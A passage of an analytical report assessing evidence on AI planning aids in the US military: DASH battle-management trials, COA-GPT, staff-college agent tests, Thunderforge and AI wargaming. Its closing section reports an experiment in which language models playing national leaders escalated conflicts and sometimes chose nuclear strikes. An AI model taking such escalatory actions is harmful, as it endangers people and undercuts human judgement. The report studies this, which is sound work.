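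Several prominent Americans spoke publicly in 2026 about how far the Air Force should trust AI. Their remarks show what they want or expect, but cannot establish what airmen think. In May, Vice President JD Vance warned graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). In July, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall compared machines with human operators and favored the machines, in a remark quoted in the title of Stassis's report (2026, *'Let the AI do it'*).

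That month, Kendall also said that simulations and exercises would be key to trust between operators and the Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). Those aircraft are not decision aids, but practice could also help a planning staff build trust in decision aids.

By September the discussion had turned to AI agents. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions before they were comfortable with agents. Permissions matter because an agent can act as well as advise, so its users have to decide what it may do without approval. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reported that experts at an Air Force conference that month warned of fast and reckless enemy agents that might operate with less oversight. That threat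 is a reason to want good agents soon, but it isn't evidence that the available ones are reliable, and an airman is sensible to distrust an untested agent. Airmen who have used a particular planning tool in a trial can judge it better than leaders speaking about AI in general.

### Why stated trust is a weak guide to reliance

Suppose an officer believes that an aid is right 75 per cent of the time. Working alone, she would be right 85 per cent of the time with an hour to study a problem, but only 60 per cent with ten minutes. If she has to choose between her own answer and the aid's, she should use her own when she has an hour and the aid's when she has ten minutes. Yet she would answer a survey question about her trust in the aid the same way in both cases. IAPS also points out that an aid's recommendations are hard to verify independently when time is short.

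One hypothesis behind the West Point experiment was that the pressures of battle would make soldiers more inclined to trust faulty advice (Defense One, 2026). Neither that experiment nor the officer surveys put anyone under such pressure, and Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Officers also may not have a free choice, because a commander can order a staff to use software that none of its members trust.

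The most direct evidence comes from West Point, where cadets' attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on how often they followed its wrong advice. With only 236 cadets, the study could have missed a small effect. Still, an army would learn more about whether its officers will catch an aid's mistakes by testing them with wrong advice than by surveying their attitudes.

### Whether the assurances officers want would help

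Surveys are better suited to finding out what officers want to know before they use a system. The American and Finnish officers asked for high accuracy, a human role and evidence of testing, among other things. Some of these assurances could raise trust without helping officers judge when to rely on a system.

One American officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that have no human to hold accountable, which mixes two different measures. Precision is the share of a system's alarms that are real, while accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right. When targets are rare, a system can have high accuracy but low precision, as in the earlier example of the hidden missile launchers, where most of an accurate detector's alarms were false. Kreps and colleagues, whose precision scale Lushenko reused, also blurred the two by describing a system with 10 per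 cent false positives as correct 90 per cent of the time. A supplier could therefore satisfy this officer with a true accuracy figure even if most of the system's alarms were false.

Explanations of how the software reached its answer may also give less assurance than hoped. Ryseff (2024) argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that they make people defer to AI more without making the team more accurate. Explanations will mostly impress officers who don't know how to find the right answer, and officers who do know don't need them. This reasoning leaves out officers who know part of the answer. Explanations did help people in that position in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, but participants still tended to accept the more reliable software's mistakes.

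A label or a well-written paragraph is less likely to satisfy the Finnish officers, who demand proof in practice. Ryseff recommends putting prototypes into realistic exercises early, so that soldiers learn from repeated use where the software is strong and where it fails. This works only if the exercises include cases where the software fails and someone tells the soldiers afterwards which answers were wrong.

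## US Air Force trials of AI planning tools

Since April 2025 the U.S. Air Force has tested prototype decision aids in simulated battles, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Most participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft from radar screens during a fight. In the best-known result, 97 per cent of one AI tool's plans were valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. Some of what the officers in charge have said in interviews about the trials is much more cautious than the official releases.

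### Thirteen decisions and two weeks of coding

The trials use a model of command and control that Colonel Jonathan Zall developed in 2022. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, it divides the whole process into 52 decisions, of which 13 belong to battle management. DASH has concentrated on three of the 13, each of which feeds the next:

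1. "Perceive actionable entity": decide which actions against an object are possible, allowed and desirable, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it.
2. "Match effectors": choose the best available weapon or other means for that action.
3. "Generate battle courses of action": add whatever else the action needs, such as a route, timing, refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming.

The other ten steps include reading orders and improving the crew's understanding of the situation. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*, officials said that industry had built its earlier products around flawed or outdated ideas of how to manage a battle, which could mean making bad decisions faster. Dividing the work into small decisions gives programmers a clear task and testers something to score. The team has yet to show that these are the right 13 steps. Brigadier General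 Jeff Valenzia, who led it, said, "We have to prove it still."

A trial lasts about two weeks and takes place in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas, where companies and allies can join more easily than on a secure base. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the routine. Battle managers first work through a scenario with the tools they normally use. Programmers watch, write software to help with the decision being studied, test it in further simulations and revise it in response to the battle managers' comments. At the end, crews use the finished tools, and the Air Force compares the results with the first run.

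### DASH 1 and the order of the runs

DASH 1, held in April 2025, covered the first of the three steps. Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools for American and Canadian crews. The official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), quotes initial results from Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the project. Average decision time fell seven-fold when people worked with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, while its errors were "on par with human error".

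If "on par" means the same error rate, three times as many valid solutions come with three times as many invalid ones. A crew that used to produce 10 valid solutions and 2 invalid ones would now have 30 valid and 6 invalid ones to sort through.

The seven-fold figure has a different weakness because the crews always worked without the tools first. By the time they used the software, they had practised on this kind of scenario for days and had spent part of that time explaining the decision to programmers, which is a good way to learn it. The second scenario was "similar but not identical" to the first, a sensible choice that kept the crews from reusing remembered answers, but it may also have been easier.

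A decision might, for example, take 14 minutes in the first run and two minutes in the last. If practice alone would have cut the time to seven minutes, practice accounts for a twofold gain and the software for a further 3.5-fold gain. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but nobody can work out its share from runs in a fixed order. The Army laboratory that tested CADET 25 years earlier avoided this problem by having half its officers start with the software. That was impossible in DASH because the software didn't exist on the first day. A second unaided run at the end, or a fresh crew, would have given a better comparison.

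Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported the gain in its headline without mentioning practice. It also credited the speed-up to the 13-step model, which it called an AI, though the model is closer to a very detailed job description.

### DASH 2 and the infrared weapon in the clouds

In July 2025, six companies and one military team built tools for the second step, choosing a weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software responded in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as crews working without it. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour.

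Other accounts of the same trial give quite different speeds. Colonel John Ohlund, who had succeeded Cannon, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines were "sixteen-fold faster". Major General Robert Claude, another member of the project, told reporters that software generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while a human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference from Claude's numbers.

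The figure of 400 is a ratio of options produced per second. The ratio of times alone is 120 (16 minutes divided by eight seconds), and Ohlund did not explain how he arrived at 16 minutes. The option counts also differ, since 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, compared with Claude's ten. All these figures may be correct for some tool and some measure. But the ratio of 400 is no use to a commander who needs one good plan, because it rises with the number of plans a tool produces, even when she can't use them all.

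The official release again described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", but Claude said its courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor although the weather was cloudy. "Hallucination" is the wrong word for this, because the software had left out a factor rather than made something up. A battle manager considers the weather without being told to, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the trials, told DefenseScoop that some of the software's decisions were inaccurate because the Air Force hadn't given it any weather variables.

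Both accounts can be true, since people and software may make the same number of mistakes but of different kinds. An officer who reviews a colleague's plan knows roughly what colleagues get wrong. She is less likely to look for a mistake that no colleague would make, and the subtler the mistake, the more she needs to know about the weapon to find it.

Some of the crews lacked that knowledge, because the scenario included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needed sensors on something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. A tool that suggests the satellite helps him, but it is most useful for the options whose flaws he is least able to spot.

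### What 6,000 options cost to check

Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". The work this takes depends on how the software presents them. If an officer had to check all of 6,000 options for 20 problems, at an assumed one minute each, it would take 100 hours. If 70 per cent were valid, 1,800 of the options would be invalid. One company's tool achieved that rate in DASH 2, though it may not have been a tool that produced 6,000 options.

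Checking every option would take an officer 100 hours and turn up 1,800 invalid ones. But the officer doesn't need all 4,200 valid options, and the DASH 2 tools ranked their options, so checking only the top three for each problem would take an hour in total. Alternatively, a second program could screen the options before anyone sees them. If it removed 90 per cent of the invalid options and mistakenly removed 5 per cent of the valid ones, 3,990 valid options and 180 invalid ones would remain.

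| What the officer checks | Options | Time | Invalid options among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6,000 | 100 hours | 1,800 |
| Everything that passes the screen | 4,170 | 69.5 hours | 180 |
| Top three per problem, no screen | 60 | 1 hour | 18 |
| Top three per problem, after the screen | 60 | 1 hour | about 3 |

Ranking saves nearly all the time and screening removes most of the errors, so a command post would want both. Checking three options takes three minutes per problem and computing takes eight seconds, which is still about five times faster than the 16 minutes Claude gave for a human staff. The gain would disappear only if each check took more than about five minutes, which might happen with flaws like the infrared one if the officer has to look up the weapon.

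The table assumes that invalid options are spread evenly and that the ranking is no better or worse than chance at picking valid ones. With an even spread, the top three options would all be wrong for only 2.7 per cent of problems (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Suppose instead that the software doesn't account for cloud and that six of the 20 targets lie under it. All 300 options for each of those six targets could be wrong. That again makes 1,800 invalid options, or 30 per cent, but the officer can go through the entire list for a cloudy target and find nothing usable. A screening program without weather data would pass them all. Ranking might even move the worst options up, because a program that doesn't account for cloud can rate a weapon as quick and cheap even though it won't work.

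DASH 2 provides some evidence that errors cluster like this. Ohlund said that a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90, so most of that tool's mistakes probably had one cause. Errors with a common cause are easier for programmers to remove between battles but more dangerous during one, unless an officer recognises the pattern and rejects the whole list.

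### DASH 3 and the 97 per cent

The third trial, in September 2025, covered generating complete courses of action. American, Canadian and British crews had an hour for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's official release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute and were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods". The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were valid.

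Ohlund, who supplied these figures, also gave most of the reasons for caution about them. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, he said the organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and the sea. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real data are classified, everyone worked from unclassified approximations in about 20 pages of documents, including spreadsheets of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. People forgot or misremembered much of this, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, does not forget.

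The best tool also had help from its developer, who before the test "had normalized all the data", reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The "under one minute" time excludes this work, which someone would have to repeat in war whenever information arrived in a new format. CADET had the same problem around 2000, but the tools in DASH 2 picked up tasking orders as they appeared in the crews' system, so part of the problem has been solved.

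The result still matters even though the problems were unfamiliar to the crews. The problems were also new to the software, and wars are full of problems that nobody trained for. If an aid can hold 20 pages of new figures in memory and a tired crew can't, that is a good reason to have one. But the 48 per cent reflects people near their worst, so it is weak evidence of how much the same tool would help a crew planning the air strikes it plans every month.

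A fair comparison would also set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew, but the release compares the best tool with people's typical performance. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results inflates its score. If six tools all had a true validity of 80 per cent, and graders judged 30 plans from each, the highest-scoring tool would score about 89 per cent on average. Luck of that size can't explain a gap of 49 points, so the best tool very probably did beat these crews on these problems. The plural in Breaking Defense's headline has less support, because the Air Force published no scores for the other tools.

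The Air Force also did not publish a score for people and software working together, although the series is named for human-machine teaming. The 97 per cent figure is for software alone, and the 48 per cent figure is for people alone. In use, a crew would review the software's plans, and a crew whose own plans are valid about half the time might reject more good plans than bad ones. Laboratory experiments have found that people sometimes reject good machine advice and sometimes accept bad advice. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Neither the release nor the interviews give the time crews took to complete them.

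The officers' accounts of the weather differ. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Finney said that it was important to include weather in DASH 3. In the official release, Ohlund said that it "wasn't a primary focus", and Henley said that the simulation could not fully incorporate it, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields manually. The crews therefore had to deal with bad weather, but the trial probably did little to show whether the new tools would still send an infrared weapon into cloud. Ohlund's team watched for hallucinations and saw none, but that doesn't answer the question, because the DASH 2 software had made its mistake without inventing anything.

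None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, Ohlund said, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps. He told SIGNAL Media that his team had "just grasped the edge" of that step.

### Three steps in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force tried linking the steps. The trial, called MASH, with "Multi-" added to the name, used software from six companies and one military team. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one program recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked weapons and other means for each recommendation, and a third added the support each pairing needed. Each program in a chain came from a different team. An "orchestrator" built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them, and the crews saw the same screen whichever programs were running.

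Chaining programs lets the Air Force replace one weak program without buying a whole new system, but it also lets errors build up. If each step is right 97 per cent of the time and mistakes are independent, three steps in a row are all right 91 per cent of the time (0.97³), and 13 steps only 67 per cent (0.97¹³). If each step is right 70 per cent of the time, the figure for three steps is 34 per cent. People can catch mistakes between steps, which improves these figures but takes time. MASH was the first DASH-type trial that could have measured how errors build up, but the Air Force has published no accuracy figures from it.

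The only figure it published comes from Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and with the tool it completed "five or six" in that time. Henley called the effect "immediate and undeniable". Ohlund was more careful in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, where he said the analysis was still under way and "initial trends" pointed to much faster decisions.

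Sochia's estimate is one man's impression after a week of practice, and the runs followed the same fixed order as in DASH 1. It is still more informative than the DASH 2 figures in seconds, because it covers the work a crew completed, not just the program's output. Five or six tasks an hour is about ten minutes each, so people were evidently still doing a good part of the work. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the laboratory, reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of the plans in the second week and credited the programmers' quick response to feedback. The crews' growing experience may also have contributed.

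In another DASH in July 2026, a Space Force member led the crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included mid-battle changes to the rules of engagement, and that software measured runs with and without the tools in real time. Frost said the data showed that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's attention, but the release gives no performance figures.

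Companies and crews could see the measurements during the trial. This helps improve a product quickly, but it makes the results a poor test of how good the product is, because programmers can tune it to score well on those measurements.

### How far the results go, and what an independent trial would add

The trials weaken the strongest sceptical claims, such as Johnson's doubt that AI could handle even routine tasks in fast-moving combat. In simulations, software written in two weeks handled timed problems with many weapons and constraints, and the best of it clearly outperformed trained people on problems new to both. The work was also less open to disputes about values than a brigade commander's decision to commit her reserve, since an expert can look up whether a jammer can reach a radar. Ohlund said after the July trial that his team was "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios" towards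 ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The earlier results are therefore little evidence of how the tools would perform against an enemy who changes his behaviour to mislead them.

The officers don't present DASH as a formal evaluation. "In a test, people go in expecting to pass," said Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, Finney's director of operations, who called the series "true experimentation". Zall told DefenseScoop that "we're not professional scientists" but that they were trying to use the scientific method. The trials seem well designed for teaching programmers what battle managers do. But results from joint development work are misleading when they circulate as comparisons between people and machines. Finney himself overstated what the trials could show when he said they could "objectively prove" that "the process was better", because the order was fixed and practice could also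 explain the improvement.

The release about DASH 3 gives the 97 per cent figure without most of the conditions that produced it, so a buyer who reads only the release will expect too much. This oversells the tools' scope and readiness, even though the speed and accuracy figures may be accurate for the trial itself. It is hardly concealment, since official releases and interviews often quote the same officers, and Ohlund described the prepared data and the unready tools as soon as a reporter asked him about the comparison.

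The same squadron also runs exercises with products closer to operational use. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the squadron tried several Palantir tools, including the Maven Smart System, and added stronger threats, bad weather, weapons shortages and closed air bases to the exercise. Finney said the tools helped crews make faster and more accurate decisions, but the article includes no measurements.

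An independent trial could reuse most of the DASH set-up. The developers would hand over finished software and take no further part. Crews who had never seen it would get a few hours' training, and half would start with the software and half without. People outside the project would write both routine and unusual problems, and would give the software data as untidy as headquarters normally receive. Graders would judge the final plans without knowing who or what had made them. Planning time would be measured until a crew was willing to give the order, so that it included all the checking. The testers would also plant mistakes like the infrared weapon, count how many the crews caught, and publish the scores of every tool.

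Such a trial would be slower and the programmers would learn less from it, so it makes sense to hold it after the sprints. Schultz said that other people make sure the software is "ready for operations" after his squadron finishes with it. In the July release, Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, who works on integration for Ohlund's team, said the next step is to move a capability to classified networks once it is "validated here". If "here" means a DASH, the software will reach those networks before anyone has measured how well crews catch its mistakes.

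## Tests of AI in army staff planning

Researchers have tested AI in army planning either by running its plans in a simulated battle or by comparing its work with that of a human staff. They use these methods because there is no reference answer for a brigade's plan, but a poor plan can score well on either.

### COA-GPT

The U.S. Army's research laboratory produced a well-documented example of the first method. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, did not train a model of their own. They used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model from late 2023 that current models far surpass, and supplied everything else as text. The system works in five steps:

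1. Instructions. The researchers tell the model to act as a commander's assistant. They add a few sentences of doctrine that list forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment, and the main tasks in attack and defence.
2. Situation. The user enters the mission, a description of the ground, and the type and exact position of every unit on both sides.
3. Draft. The model returns a plan with a short justification and one command for each friendly unit. The unit either moves to a point and fights whatever it meets, or attacks a particular enemy unit.
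4. Feedback. The software draws the plan on a map, the user types corrections, and the model rewrites the plan.
5. Simulation. Once the user approves the plan, the software plays it out several times and reports a score and the losses. In the experiment, the model did not use these results to revise the plan again.

The test battle was an attack across a river with four bridges, in a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units faced 17 enemy ones. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times.

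Even without human corrections, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than every earlier AI system tried on this scenario, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units.

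The comparison with the expert was uneven. The expert steered the units throughout the battle with a mouse and keyboard, while COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, which Goecks and Waytowich suggest may explain its losses. But COA-GPT also had help from "human feedback", which consisted of the same two scripted instructions for every plan. The second was to send only the scout to one bridge, split the ground force into two groups and advance on the enemy's artillery, which already settles most of the plan. The higher scores after feedback therefore mainly show that the model can turn a commander's sentence into orders for 16 units. This is still useful, because officers had to enter such details in a fixed form with the older planning program CADET. The uncorrected plans are better evidence that the model can find a workable plan by itself, but there were only five per version.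 The game is almost deterministic, so repeating each plan ten times added little information.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Vincenzo Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, objects to how the experiment defined success. He compares the scoring to the body count, the tally of enemy dead that American commanders used to measure progress in Vietnam. He cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of those commanders considered it an effective measure. COA-GPT's scoring rules do give the same score to very different outcomes. A plan scores 160 if all 16 units cross, each destroys one enemy unit and all 16 are then lost, and it also scores 160 if all 16 cross and neither side loses anything. The rules list no points for reaching the objective. The comparison with Vietnam holds for the choice of what to count but not for the accuracy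 of the count, because units there inflated their figures to please superiors, whereas a simulation counts correctly.

Gallitelli's more damaging objection is that the experiment leaves out the fog and friction of war, Clausewitz's terms for uncertainty and for everything that goes wrong. The model knew where every enemy unit was, and the enemy either defended fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol. The experiment therefore did not test problems such as judging whether a river crossing is a feint. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge that their enemy was simplistic and planned to build one with intentions of its own.

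The criticism that COA-GPT may produce plans fitted to the simulation is less convincing, because the model never trained on this game and didn't see its scores. That criticism applies better to the older systems that learned from thousands of simulated battles. It would also apply to COA-GPT if its developers kept rewording the instructions until the scores rose.

Gallitelli wants to improve such software, partly because it can offer dozens of plans, while a staff has time for only two or three. His proposed "COA-GPT 2.0" would treat the enemy's positions as uncertain, attach a confidence estimate and a range of risk to each plan, and revise orders during the battle. A staff might then learn that a plan succeeds against eight of ten likely enemy layouts but fails disastrously against the other two, which an average score would hide.

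The laboratory has kept developing the system and in July 2026 took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. In the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, programme manager Amar Marathe promises that COA-GPT will make planners "faster, more efficient, and more effective". The 2024 experiment can't support that promise because no planning staff took part.

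### Fourteen students against two

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructor Thad Weist and the student Major Skyler Kepley, describes a classroom test at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen student planners carried out mission analysis by conventional methods, and two other students built AI agents to do the same job on Palantir Vantage, a platform for connecting language models to an organisation's documents.

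The first agent read the order, its annexes and Army manuals, then listed tasks, constraints, assumptions and shortages. Another analysed the ground and the enemy. A third combined their results into a timeline, a mission statement and proposed criteria for judging plans, and a fourth turned everything into briefing slides. The agents ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025.

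The 14 students took about five hours and the pair took two, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. The five-hour figure excludes the half-hour of rehearsal listed for the conventional staff, because the article lists none for the pair. In total, the students used about 70 person-hours and the pair used four. A unit that reused its agents could also save much of the set-up hour. But the pair's two hours include no separate time for human validation of the output, which Weist and Kepley call essential.

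They rated the AI briefing at 60 per cent "equivalence" to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on pictures. The intelligence section got only 30 per cent, because the agent could describe obstacles and likely enemy positions in words but couldn't draw them on a map. The briefing also lacked a risk assessment, which Weist and Kepley attribute to a gap in the agents' instructions. Such omissions are hard to catch because an officer can check every sentence on a slide without noticing that a whole topic is missing.

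The article names no independent judge and doesn't report that anyone graded the briefings blind. Equivalence is an odd measure of quality, because 100 per cent means an exact match with the students' work. An agent would therefore score higher by repeating the students' mistakes than by correcting them. Weist and Kepley themselves thought the agents' mission and problem statements were clearer than the human versions, an advantage this scale can't measure.

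The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of team size and individual skill, because it had only one team on each side and one scenario. Two people need far less coordination than fourteen, so two good students without agents might also have finished early, perhaps with a less detailed product. To isolate the agents' contribution, the college would need several pairs with agents and several without, assigned at random, and full staffs with and without them. CADET's developers ran a better comparison, with blind grading, more than twenty years earlier.

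The classroom result is more believable for reading orders and listing tasks, because other users report something similar. In an account published by the Modern War Institute, a brigade reported that AI helped most with clerical work during a training rotation. It picked out tasks and deadlines from the division's order faster and with fewer errors than people did by hand. The brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour, which gave them more time. An instructor and a graduate reported in War on the Rocks that students who used an AI tool for joint planning also used it mostly early on, especially for mission analysis. The few who kept using it in later steps said its answers were better there, but they may have been the most skilled or enthusiastic users.

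An article in Military Strategy Magazine questions whether language models are yet suitable for the harder planning done at the operational and strategic levels. It draws on experiments with theatre army staff officers at the U.S. Army War College. The Pentagon, however, is trying its best-known AI planning project at theatre commands.

### Thunderforge and the 36 per cent

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead the Thunderforge project in March 2025. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that Anduril and Microsoft joined as partners. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the unit had asked for faster joint planning that would keep "rigor and human judgment".

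In Thunderforge, several agents examine a war plan at the same time, each from the viewpoint of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses the planners may have overlooked. A supply agent, for instance, might flag that a ship can reach its firing position but can't refuel afterwards. Unlike with COA-GPT, people can write the plan first and use the software to critique it. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* explains that the finished system is also meant to search internal databases and run the Pentagon's own simulations.

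Indo-Pacific Command, which runs American forces in the Pacific, was the first user of Thunderforge. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One that headquarters staff would use it in the Pacific Sentry exercise to assess courses of action against a simulated enemy (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025). European Command was to follow. By October 2026 the technology was in use at both commands, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America news digest summarising a Breaking Defense item.

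The same digest contains the strongest claim about AI in staff planning. According to the digest, "a leading defense research organization" ran independent tests in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. The digest then describes a new Scale AI eBook. The figure reappears on the sign-up page for that eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Defense One hosts the page and Scale AI sponsors it.

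The underlying test could not be found. Neither page names the research organisation, the number of teams, the planning problem or the graders, and the digest doesn't specify that the teams used Thunderforge. A controlled trial with several teams would be much better evidence than the college's classroom test, and the claimed saving of 36 per cent is modest beside the college's 60 per cent. The claim may well be true, but buyers have little reason to rely on it until someone publishes the study.

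The claim is also broader on the sign-up page than in the digest. In the digest, the 36 per cent applies to mission analysis, while on the sign-up page the advertised cut is in "strategic and operational planning time". Suppose a battalion has eight hours to plan and spends two and a half of them on mission analysis. Cutting that step by 36 per cent saves 54 minutes, or about 11 per cent of the planning time. The word "faster" is also ambiguous. If it means that teams worked at 1.36 times the normal rate, the step took only about 26 per cent less time.

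Even a sound test may not stay valid for long, because headquarters change their models. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026) reports that Indo-Pacific Command, which had used AI throughout its headquarters, had to speed up its plans to become "model-neutral". Being able to swap models protects a staff from suddenly losing its software. But a new model may make different mistakes, so the staff's experience of when to distrust the old one is a less reliable guide.

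### What a staff learns by planning

All these tests score a product, such as a plan or a briefing. Staff officers often argue that the work of planning also matters because it teaches them the problem. Suppose a staff places its reserve at a crossroads because the southern ford is too deep for tanks. If the water drops, the officers who argued over the placement will know that one of the plan's assumptions no longer holds. An officer who only read a well-written draft may remember where the reserve is but not why it is there.

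On this view, the labour saved in the classroom test was also lost study time. By the end of the conventional analysis, fourteen people had spent hours working on the order. In the other team, only two people had worked on it, and they had spent half their time setting up software. Weist and Kepley acknowledge that a coherent AI draft can hide conflicts between priorities that a human staff would have discovered by arguing. They also mention that junior officers who stop doing the analysis lose skill. That loss would matter most in an emergency. Jensen and Strohmeyer, who favour much smaller staffs, still expect officers to verify the software's recommendations and take over if the networks fail, which officers can't do well without practice.

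Weist and Kepley reply that agents free a staff from routine compilation, leaving more time for framing the problem and questioning assumptions. The three hours saved in their test would be enough for a four-turn war game, which American divisions have skipped in exercises. Officers may well understand their plan better if they spend that time trying to defeat it rather than copying tasks out of an order.

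Whether staff officers can use the hours saved by automated planning for longer discussions depends on the commander and the army's budget. The commander may use the time to attack sooner, which is sometimes right. The army may use it to cut posts, which would leave the remaining officers without the extra time for discussion. Gallitelli counts smaller staffs among the advantages of automated planning.

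Some ways of using the software preserve more of the learning than others. Officers could do a short analysis themselves before they open the agents' version, then discuss the differences, though this would use up some of the time saved. They could also write the plan themselves and use agents to look for weaknesses in it, as Thunderforge's design allows. Testers could compare these arrangements by taking away the briefing slides, announcing that a bridge has collapsed or the enemy has appeared in the south, and measuring how quickly each staff revises its plan soundly.

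## AI in wargames and what a simulated battle can show

A staff can also test its plan against an opponent. In a wargame, people play the opposing sides and choose moves, and an umpire decides what each move achieves. Wargames are used to explore what people decide and why. A combat simulation is software that calculates results from values people have entered, such as the range of a radar or the share of missiles that hit. Its results show what would happen if those values were right. Many exercises combine the two, with officers choosing the moves and a simulation calculating the losses.

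AI can do several jobs in such exercises, and each has its own way of going wrong.

| Job | What the software does | A mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Build the scenario | Drafts the crisis, the intelligence reports and answers to players' questions | Gives a unit equipment it doesn't own |
| Play a side | Chooses moves for an enemy, an ally or a staff adviser | Plays every enemy in the same way |
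| Decide outcomes | Rules on whether a move succeeds | Rules differently on the same move next time |
| Repeat the battle | Runs a plan thousands of times with different luck | Repeats one wrong assumption thousands of times |
| Summarise the play | Sorts transcripts and notes and looks for patterns | Leaves out the argument behind a decision |

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, welcome AI for building scenarios, helping umpires and analysing notes. They object to games in which language models play every side, because wargames exist to study human judgement and these games produce data only about the models. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reply that people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so the AI's part deserves study too. On either view, experiments with AI players don't show how people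 would fight.

### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early experiment in which a single language model controlled eight invented nations in a simulated world for 14 turns. Each turn, the model chose each nation's actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, all long out of date, and ran the simulation ten times for each combination of model and opening situation. The three opening situations were a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

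They gave each action an escalation score, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear strike, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28. After the first turn every model's average score was above zero, and no model's score had fallen significantly by the end. In the neutral situation, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any situation, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 per cent of the time.

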